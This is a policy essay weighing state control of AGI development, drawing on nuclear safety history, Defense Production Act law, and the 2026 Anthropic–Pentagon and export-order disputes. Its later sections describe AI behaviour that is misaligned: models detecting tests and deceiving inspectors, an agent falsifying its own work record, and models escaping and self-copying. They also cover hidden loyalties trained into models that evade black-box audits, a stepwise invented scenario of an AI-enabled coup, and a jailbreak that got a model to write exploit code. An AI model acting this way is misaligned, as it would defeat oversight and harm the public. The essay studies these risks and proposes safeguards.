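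During the 1960s, critics increasingly accused the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of being too lax about radiation limits, reactor design and where companies could build, according to *Our History*, a page by its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work as the commission expected. By 1974, both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted to separate its promotion from its regulation. Congress abolished the AEC that year, giving responsibility for safety to the NRC and the rest of the AEC's work to a research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

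The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest was milder than a government AGI project's would be. Private companies owned most of the power reactors, so the commission could blame them for an accident. An agency that both built AGI and judged its safety would have to fault its own work if it found a problem.

A government in a hurry can recombine the two jobs after separating them. The Energy Department has recently been authorizing some test reactors itself, and Nuclear News (2025) described companies as in a "race" to start them by 4 July 2026. The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require the same department to test advanced AI for loss of control. The department has deep technical expertise, but it also does its own AI research. If it ran a national AGI project, it would be in much the same position as the AEC.

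### Mayak and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union built its first plutonium works, Mayak, in a closed city in the Urals in the 1940s. Its managers had orders to produce bomb material as fast as possible. From 1949 to 1956 the plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, even though villagers downstream drank the water. Officials eventually moved many of the villagers away but did not tell them why.

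In September 1957 the cooling system on a tank of nuclear waste failed, and the tank exploded. The fallout contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometers long, and the authorities evacuated roughly 10,000 people over the next two years. They did not publicly admit the explosion until 1989. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote about the disaster in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. The CIA had known about an accident for years but had not disclosed it.

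The secrecy made it harder for anyone to learn from Mayak's mistakes. Engineers in other countries stored similar waste in tanks and could have used a full account of the explosion. Mayak also had seven accidental nuclear chain reactions between 1953 and 1968, as many as all American nuclear processing plants combined have ever had. Pressure to produce plutonium was one cause, but independent inspectors and a public record would have made it harder for managers to continue the same practices.

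In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the official explanation convinced some American scientists for years. The KGB took away hospital records, but two local pathologists hid some tissue samples. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the region at the time of the accident, acknowledged that the military was responsible. The weapons program continued after the accident and moved much of its anthrax production to Kazakhstan.

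Five days before the Sverdlovsk leak, a privately owned reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant, and about half of its core melted. A presidential commission published its findings within seven months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then put much more emphasis on operator training, emergency planning and small equipment failures that could lead to severe accidents. The accident probably killed nobody, but it changed the nuclear industry far more than Sverdlovsk changed the Soviet weapons program.

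The Soviet Union was also a dictatorship, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of state ownership. American weapons plants are a better guide to what a secret project might do in a democracy. In December 1949 the AEC's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine to test methods of detecting Soviet plants. Nearby residents learned of this only in 1986. The 1974 reform put commercial reactors under the NRC but left the weapons plants to inspect themselves, and Congress didn't create an outside safety board for them until 1988. A year later, the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a federal bomb factory near Denver, to look for evidence of environmental crimes.

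American secrecy was less complete than Soviet secrecy, and courts and reporters eventually broke through it, but the two countries had a similar problem. When one agency owns a plant, inspects it and decides what the public may know, the inspectors work for people who want more output. If they find a fault, their superiors have to pay for the repairs and explain why nobody noticed sooner. In an ordinary industry, an injured neighbor might sue or a newspaper might investigate, which gives managers a reason to fix problems early. Secrecy removes most of that pressure and can also stop engineers at one plant from hearing what went wrong at another.

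Companies hide failures as well. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company admitted that it had falsified safety records at its reactors for years. The 2011 disaster at its Fukushima plant caused far more damage than the company could pay for, and the Japanese government had to take control of the company. A company's owners can lose only what they have invested, so they have less reason than the public does to spend money preventing a rare catastrophe. A government cannot avoid paying for the damage in the same way, but the officials who took the risk may have left office by the time it has to pay.

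### What states have done well

A government can pay for safety work that no customer would buy, and it can wait years for results. The best evidence for this is the American nuclear arsenal, which peaked at more than 30,000 warheads in the 1960s and has never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Weapons laboratories spent decades on designs that would survive fires and crashes. Under one of their standards, if a bomb's conventional explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion must be less than one in a million.

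Governments' record includes narrow escapes. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to arm it. None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but that does not prove the risk was low. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of an explosion, there would still have been about a 19 percent chance (0.95³²) of avoiding one altogether. In some of the early accidents the risk was zero because the military had kept the nuclear core out of the bomb, which was a sensible precaution.

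The Cold War also delayed safety improvements that engineers already knew how to make. In 1974 Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, warned that some older types of weapon might not be safe in a fire. The Air Force kept one of those types, a short-range missile, on bombers ready for takeoff until 1990. Although the Air Force had no commercial competitors, its commanders did not want to weaken their forces while the Soviet Union kept its own on alert.

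The two superpowers' navies show how much state programs can differ. The US Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. The Soviet navy, also state-run and secretive, had several, some of them fatal. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the American program for three decades, was responsible for both building the reactors and keeping them safe. The AEC was broken up because combining such roles was thought to compromise safety, but Rickover was unusually strict and had enough support in Congress to resist pressure from the rest of the navy. A government copying his program would need to find a similar director and keep that person in the job.

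A single public owner can also spread lessons quickly if it is willing to share them. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites 1993 research that attributed the high reliability of French reactors to standard designs and a single national utility. American reactors have since overtaken them. From 2009 to 2018, American reactors were available 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for French ones. These figures measure reliability, not safety, but they suggest that a monopoly's early advantage in learning may not last.

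### A hazard that can act

An AI system, unlike plutonium, might behave better when it is being inspected. If it could tell when it was being tested, it could pass every test and still be dangerous. Staff who had spent years on the system might be too ready to believe good results. Outsiders with different methods would have a better chance of catching the deception, but it would be hard for a secret project to let many of them in.

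AI might also do some of the inspecting. Developers already use models to monitor other models, and a state project short of staff with security clearances would probably rely on them heavily. The agent in the British government's August case falsified the record of its own work. If something similar happened inside a state project, its director might sincerely report that all was well, whereas the managers at Mayak knew they were dumping waste in the river.

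An AGI project also might not be able to learn from its mistakes as nuclear engineers did. Weapons designers had time to find and correct faults after the accidents of the 1950s and 1960s because each accident stayed in one place. An AI system that escaped and copied itself might not give its developers a second chance. This strengthens the argument for government ownership, because a government can more easily than a company take the time for long tests before anything has gone wrong. However, the AEC and the Air Force also had the option to wait and often chose not to.

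Secrecy could do the most harm by keeping small warnings from people outside the project. Congress could ask about the break-ins of July 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed them. A national project might have classified the same incidents to avoid showing China its weaknesses. It could in principle guard its model weights closely and still publish accounts of what its models had done. Without such accounts, Congress would know only what the project's director chose to report.

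## Could a government take over the developers and keep their abilities?

Congress has never written a law for taking over an AI company, so a president who wanted to act quickly would have to use laws meant for other things. The most important is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, to let the president direct private industry for national defense. Presidents of both parties have since used it for many other purposes, Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*. In October 2026 the Trump administration turned to it to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

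### What the Defense Production Act allows

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can issue a priority order, which makes a company serve the government before its other customers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that officials issue these orders regularly, even for software. An AI developer that received one would have to give the government priority access to its models. The government would get the same models as everyone else, and the company could keep training new ones as fast as it liked.

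The act's other main powers go further. The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense needs. The government used the allocation power in the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the power since. Courts have therefore had few chances to rule on its limits.

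The allocation power probably comes closest to letting a president slow the race. He might order data centers to reserve most of their chips for defense work or safety tests, leaving fewer for training. To control the chips' distribution across the civilian market, he would have to find that they were scarce and essential to defense, which a court might well accept. But he would be using a law meant to increase production to restrict it, and the companies would certainly challenge him.

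Lawyers also disagree about whether the act can make a company change its product or the terms on which it sells it. Rozenshtein considers what the government might demand from Anthropic, whose contracts restricted how the military could use its Claude models:

| Demand | Argument for the government | Argument for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the government first | The act clearly allows it | Little |
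| Supply Claude without the contract's restrictions | It is the same model on different terms, and the president may set conditions when he allocates services | The restrictions are part of the product, and nobody can buy Claude without them |
| Retrain Claude to remove its safeguards | The act's definition of services includes developing critical technology | This would be a new product, and forcing a company to make it might violate free speech |

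Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad language slightly favors the government on the contract terms. Retraining would be harder to justify, because the rules under the act normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, though the Commerce Department can override this. Courts are also skeptical when officials claim enormous powers based on vague wording, as the Supreme Court recently was about Trump's emergency tariffs.

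A company that deliberately disobeys an order commits a crime. The maximum fine is only $10,000, but the people responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year. Rozenshtein expects a developer to obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. He adds that officials may not need to win in court if the threat alone persuades the company.

### The steel mills and the duty to pay

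In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. The companies sued, and eight weeks after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman had no power to do it. Congress had not authorized the seizure, and in 1947 it had rejected a proposal to grant a similar power.

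When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Defense Production Act contained a procedure for requisitioning property, but his lawyers had called it too slow for the crisis. Congress let that procedure lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still allows the president to take over a plant that refuses an order for the armed forces, but Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind. It is unclear whether a president could legally use it to seize a company's model weights.

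A president would be much safer legally with a new law. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the steel case that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his actions and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before. Congress settled the owners' compensation about three months after the takeover.

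The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, usually at market value. The Supreme Court applied this to a temporary takeover of a coal mine in 1951, and in 1984 it held that trade secrets can count as property. So the government might owe a developer a great deal for copying its weights and training methods, even if the company kept its computers.

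A funding round shortly before June 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). With OpenAI at $852 billion, the two companies alone would cost about $1.8 trillion. The Constitution does not require payment in advance, so the expense need not delay a takeover, but it could easily deter Congress from authorizing one.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

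In February 2026 the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. American defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

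According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable rather than as a danger to national security, and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

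Anthropic refused. On the 27th, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He did not carry out the threat to use the act. On 4 March, the day after he signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond first. She struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked.

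On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

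In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

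The Pentagon could shut Anthropic out within days, and its lawyer later told the appeals court that it chose the designation because it had to act quickly (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). But nine months later the law was still unsettled, and the designation had not helped the Pentagon get Claude on its own terms. Refusing to buy from a company is one of the easiest things a government can do, and much easier than making the company work for it.

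Hegseth also wanted to remove a developer's limits on its own AI, which is the opposite of what people worried about loss of control want. He told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Rozenshtein writes that other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Competition between the companies therefore strengthened the government's position, which gives officials some reason to preserve that competition. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on the ground that the military cannot plan around a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable concern for a military, but it is unrelated to how fast its suppliers train new models.

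### The June export order

The government's other attempt was faster and, for a while, more successful. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted organizations working on cyber defense. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

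The department was using its power over exports. Under American export rules, letting a foreigner in California use a controlled technology can count as exporting it. Digital Applied (2026) describes the order as an "is informed" notice, in which officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence instead of writing a general rule. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

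A report from Amazon had alarmed officials. Its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model point out flaws in software and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models, including some of its competitors', could find the same flaws. The company had reason to play down the problem, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter blocks more harmless requests too. It also promised officials early access to important new models, along with computing power for testing them.

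On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

This episode is better evidence that a government can control a developer than the Pentagon's dispute. With one letter, the government cut off hundreds of millions of people from a leading model in an evening, and Anthropic made changes to restore access. The legal basis is untested because Anthropic obeyed and negotiated instead of suing. Export powers would be harder to challenge in court than most government powers, since Congress exempted decisions under them from much of the usual court review.

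But the order was about misuse by hackers, and it did not slow the race. OpenAI and Google could keep selling their models, so the order mostly held back one competitor. It also did not stop Anthropic's American staff from training the next model. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, suggested people who fear extinction from AI might welcome the order anyway because it could slow development.

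The effect would be very different if the Commerce Department sent the same letter to every American developer at once. Anthropic complained that the government's standard, if it applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Companies could still train models and use them internally, though without their foreign researchers. Chinese developers could carry on as before and might gain staff. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, told his followers in June that such orders could persuade Chinese-born researchers to go home.

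### What might leave with the staff

A government can stop a training run without knowing how it works. But to continue the research or make the models safer, it would need people who do know, and it cannot force them to stay.

Hallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that most takeovers would fail because key staff would leave. Hallard spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer and describes the work as much less orderly than steelmaking. No known method reliably produces a better model. Teams guess at settings and often cannot explain why an experiment worked, and much of what they know is not written down. A handful of people can make the difference between a leading developer and an average one. Many of them are already rich, and California does not enforce contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor.

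Meta is Hallard's main example. It hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, some for tens of millions of dollars, but had not caught up by early 2026. If a company with that much money and computing power could not catch up by hiring, a ministry would probably find it harder. The example also suggests that moving the right people is not enough, because they may work well only in their original team.

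To show how a takeover could go wrong, Hallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to strip the safeguards out of a model:

1. Staff deliver the new model, but slowly. They stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves.
2. Three or four important people resign, probably senior alignment researchers first. Managers reorganize their teams, which delays everyone else.
3. Investors become nervous, and the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered.
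4. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff.
5. Customers leave for better models, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

Hallard calls this a thought experiment and says many of the details will turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's experience in 2026 partly tests the early steps, and it went less badly than the thought experiment. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but investors valued it at nearly a trillion dollars, and it still has some of the strongest models. The test is limited because the government never took control of Anthropic or made it retrain anything, and because employees may have worked harder for a company that was standing up to pressure.

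The staff's reaction would probably depend on what the government wanted. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, when the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's restrictions. Four months later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers asked the government to help prepare for a slowdown. So a project that began by removing safeguards might lose the alignment researchers first, as Hallard expects. A project that began with a pause might keep them and lose people who wanted to build faster or get richer, which would be much better for preventing loss of control.

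Hallard also counts every delay as a failure, because the aim in the story is to have the best AI. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly could accept many of those delays, as long as no other developer took the lead. If the government took over only Anthropic, another developer would take the lead almost at once. If the government took over every American developer, the main danger would be China, which Hallard put about seven months behind in early 2026. A year of confusion in the merged project could use up that lead without producing any safety research.

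### Can AI replace the people who leave?

Hallard admits that AI may weaken this argument, because every leading developer is trying to automate its research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one that depends on 15 executives and many AI agents would be more like an ordinary defense contractor. The agents run on the company's own models, so a government that took the weights and the data centers would also get much of the workforce. Hallard thinks the government might do best to wait until developers reach that point. By then, however, a company would also have fewer people who could refuse an improper order.

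The number of staff a government could do without would depend on how reliably AI agents finish research tasks by themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that agents completed half of the tasks researchers gave them. If a project needed four such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the agents, they would finish it about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). The rate would be higher if agents could recognize a failure and try again, but somebody would still have to notice the less obvious failures.

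A success rate like this would also cover only work researchers chose to hand over. It would not measure how well an agent could decide which experiment to run next, and much of the unwritten knowledge Hallard describes is about such choices.

Better agents could change this result quickly. If they completed 90 percent of single tasks, they would finish the four-task project about 66 percent of the time. Hallard's objection might then apply to only a few dozen people at each company, though Hallard thinks a group that small could keep a lot of bargaining power.

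A government that took over a developer in 2026 would need hundreds of staff who might resign. If it waited until AI agents could do most of the research, it might keep nearly all of the developer's abilities even if those staff left. But AI progress might by then be too fast for people to follow, leaving very little time to use those abilities carefully, which is a problem if the takeover is meant to make AI safer.

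### Whether a takeover could come in time

A takeover would be in time if the government could get legal authority, secure the laboratories and get the research working again before AI became too dangerous to manage. To use invented numbers, if Congress took two months to pass a law, officials took four more to vet the staff, and the teams took another six to recover from losing people, the project would lose a year. That might be acceptable if AGI were five years away. But if AI could go from automating research to superintelligence in nine months, the government would be running a half-working laboratory when the danger was greatest. It would have more time if it could order every American developer to stop training on the first day, though China could use that time as well.

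Congress could remove the first delay by passing a law in advance that sets out when the president may take control and how the government would pay. Without such a law, much would depend on how judges handle emergencies. Truman kept the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against him, and a court that let an AI seizure stand while it heard the case might give a president enough time to do something irreversible. A ruling by the full appeals court in Anthropic's case would show how much judges will defer to claims of urgency, but not what the Defense Production Act allows.

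The government could also test Hallard's argument before any takeover. It could ask a developer to let a team from a national laboratory repeat one of the developer's older training runs, using only the company's code, documents and AI agents. If the team produced a model of similar quality within a few weeks, unwritten knowledge would matter less than Hallard thinks. A failure would at least show which people the government most needed to keep. The government could also survey researchers anonymously about whether they would work for a state project, and whether their answer would change if the project's first order was to pause.

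## What concentrated state control would cost, and which safeguards could limit it

If a government takeover of AGI development succeeded, one organisation would have the country's most capable AI and most of the people who know how to build it. The president, or a few officials inside the project, might then be able to ignore Congress, the courts and the voters, perhaps permanently. As Seth Herd argued, this danger would remain even if the AI reliably obeyed its operators.

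### How a single project concentrates power

When several companies have models of similar ability, their experts can examine one another's products. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that led to the export order of June 2026. After a merger, most of these experts would work for the government project, and nobody outside it would have a comparable system to test its models against. Forethought adds that a project without competitors has less reason to guarantee that its models serve society rather than the people who built them.

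The public would probably lose access to the best models too. A company with competitors has to sell its newest model quickly or lose customers, but a monopoly could sell an older one at a high price and keep the newest for itself. When one reader objected that people could wait a few more years for the benefits of AI, Forethought replied that it was worried about the imbalance of power between those with advanced AI and those without. For instance, a newspaper that suspected the government of falsifying its accounts would have to investigate with much weaker AI than the government had.

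The project would also be hard to separate from the executive branch. Forethought notes that because there is only one president, each project can work more closely with the White House when there are fewer of them. A single project would gain access to the government's other resources but lose much of its ability to refuse requests. Anthropic was able to reject the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and then sue because it was a separate company. If the director of a government project refused the same terms, the president could immediately appoint a replacement.

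Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and AI could remove that need. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel army units seized Berlin, but many civil servants would not work for them and a general strike shut down the city. Their government collapsed after four days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators still voted the order down, and the Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had done as little as they could. AI researchers have similar power. In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, and within days it did. The threat would have put little pressure on the board if AI agents had been able to do the staff's work.

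Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each would go along with a probability of 90 percent. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If AI replaced 17 of them, the plotters would need only three people, and the chance would rise to about 73 percent. Real commanders may not decide independently, because they watch one another. A refusal can spread among them, but so can the belief that the coup has already succeeded.

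AI could replace soldiers and officials even if several companies supplied it. A single project makes this more dangerous because copies of one model would probably do the work in every part of the government. Whoever controlled that model's training would then have power over the whole government.

### Coups and hidden loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They think three developments would make this easier:

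1. Leaders replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them and will not refuse an illegal order.
2. Somebody builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the government and army later adopt.
3. A few people have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

"AI-Enabled Coups," a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI developer could use advanced AI to seize power. The risk grows if only a few people have access to the most powerful systems, which would almost certainly happen under a single state project. The paper advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

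The second risk, that a model is secretly loyal to someone, is the least familiar. The loyalty might be to a hostile state or to an executive at an AI company, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). A secretly loyal model might give an official's opponents slightly worse advice for years, or behave normally until the day of a coup. If it also helped to train the next generation of models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

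In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 found that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's information about who made it. The case shows that a widely used model can favor its owner's views without anyone announcing it, though it is not evidence of a plot.

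Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a hidden loyalty into small open models. Outside testing mostly failed to detect it, but checking the training data revealed it. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* describes a similar experiment in which auditors found a hidden goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. Most outside auditors can only ask a model questions, and a secret government project would be especially reluctant to give them more access.

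Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that more than 60 percent of American federal employees use AI every day, so a compromised model would soon affect ordinary government work. *Secretly Loyal AIs* calls the problem "very tractable" because developers already have many tools to reduce the risk and mainly need to adopt them. This may well be right, but it assumes that the people in charge want to find a hidden loyalty, which they will not if they put it there themselves.

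Competition does not always protect against hidden loyalties in AI models. Forethought acknowledges that a chief executive in a fierce race could more easily justify skipping the checks that would reveal them. A company with several rivals may therefore be more likely to release such a model, although its rivals would also be more likely to detect the problem.

### From a merger to a seizure of power

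An invented example shows how these dangers could combine:

1. Congress is alarmed by Chinese progress and merges the American developers into one project. The president chooses its director.
2. AI agents learn to do most of the research. The director cites the threat of spies and reduces the human research staff from 2,000 to 60. The public gets only an older model.
3. The president asks the director to make the next model obey his office even when an order is illegal. A few loyal employees add this to the training data, and the official safety tests do not look for it.
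4. The army, the police and most federal agencies adopt the model, because it is the only one available.
5. The president loses an election and refuses to leave. Judges rule against him, but the systems that run much of the government obey him, and the people who might once have refused no longer hold the relevant jobs.

With several developers, the plan would most likely fail at step 4. Government agencies could buy AI from different companies, so a loyalty hidden in one company's model would give the president control of only part of the government. To control all of it, he would need accomplices at every supplier. If a plot had a 30 percent chance of succeeding undetected at any one company, its chance of succeeding at three would be less than 3 percent (0.3³). Engineers at a rival company could also compare its model with the suspect one and report any strange differences. For the same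 reason, *AI-enabled coups* recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

This protection depends on suppliers being willing to refuse. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's restrictions by turning to companies that would accept its terms. A president planning a coup could do the same, dropping reluctant suppliers until only obedient ones were left, but he would have to do it in public and over many months.

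### Would a private monopoly be any safer?

Supporters of a state project can reply that a company with a monopoly on AGI would pose similar dangers, and that voters could not remove its chief executive. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that a handful of powerful companies already train the frontier models, so power would be concentrated even if the government did nothing.

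A private monopoly has no army of its own, but it could become the military's AI supplier. If the Defense Department bought all its AI from one company, that company's chief executive could build a secret loyalty into the weapons and planning systems, as the president does in the example. Government experts might be no more able to detect it than outsiders are today. With a state project, Congress can at least summon the director and refuse funding, and voters can replace the president the director reports to.

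Elections protect people only if they happen in time and the loser leaves office. A president with a four-year term might gain control of a superintelligence and use it before the next election. A government would also be harder to stop than a company's chief executive, because nobody inside the country has more force than the government. On balance, elections are a good reason to prefer state control to a private monopoly, but a weaker reason to prefer it to several competing companies.

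### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists about how the United States could make a centralized AGI project less dangerous, but she takes no position on whether the country should have one. Her proposals mainly address loss of control and misuse, and she leaves the wider problem of concentrated power to others. Some of the proposals would also make a coup harder.

| Feature | What it would involve | Use against a seizure of power |
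|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports on dangerous abilities, an emergency line to the president and a dissent channel | Good if the warnings also reach people outside the executive branch |
| Pause protocols | Power for any employee to halt a training run, and fixed points at which work stops until the board approves | Could interrupt the training of a corrupted model |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal power to refuse training runs | Strong, if the board checks for hidden loyalties and the president cannot easily dismiss its members |
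| Audit and risk monitoring | An inspector who looks for weaknesses in safety work, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe | Good if the inspector has the weights and training data |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on China's progress and plans for crises, including a coup from inside the project | Useful against a rebellious director, useless against the president |
| Verification project | Research on ways to check that countries comply with an AI treaty | Little |
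| Automated research plan | Limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how much they can speed up the work | Keeps more people in a position to notice a plot or refuse to help |

The board is the most important of these. Congress would give it the power to approve or refuse each training run at a new level of computing power, and each use of a new model in the project's own research. Before steps such as starting to train a model or first using it inside the project, staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. If they could not make one, the project would have to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks long pauses are likely, because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for AI much more capable than today's.

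American precedents for such a board vary in strength. The Interim Committee, which advised on the atomic bomb in 1945, and the four physicists who advised the committee could only make recommendations. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can inspect the Energy Department's weapons plants and require the department to respond to its recommendations, but the department may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules, and Hastings-Woodhouse considers it the closest match. The president nominates the members of the safety board and the commission, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three of the safety board's five members may belong to the same party.

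She wants a supermajority for risky or irreversible steps. If an AGI board had five members and needed four votes, the three from the president's party could not approve a training run alone, and any two members could block one. This would be a strong check on a hurried director. But she would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety, so that it did not become too powerful itself, and leave decisions about the strategic use of AI to the rest of the government. In the invented example, the board could refuse the corrupted model at step 3 if the safety case had to cover hidden loyalties, but it would have no authority over a president who openly used an approved model to break the law.

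Under the pause rules, even a junior employee could stop a training run that looked dangerous. The employee would call a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the halt without asking anyone else. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it could talk people out of stopping it. The employee would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer one. The president could also order a halt, but only the board could settle a serious dispute about whether to resume.

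Toyota uses a similar system in its factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. In an AGI project, however, a foreign agent on the staff could keep stopping the work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests limiting the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. She also considers letting employees only request a pause, which would be safer against sabotage but too slow if an AI could escape within minutes.

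The dissent channel is for disagreements that can be settled more slowly. Employees at the NRC can formally challenge a technical decision, and a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the case. An AGI project could draw the panel from its audit team. Employees could stay anonymous by having a colleague represent them, and could appeal if the panel did not resolve the concern. Managers would have to resolve a complaint, whereas some agencies only require them to read it.

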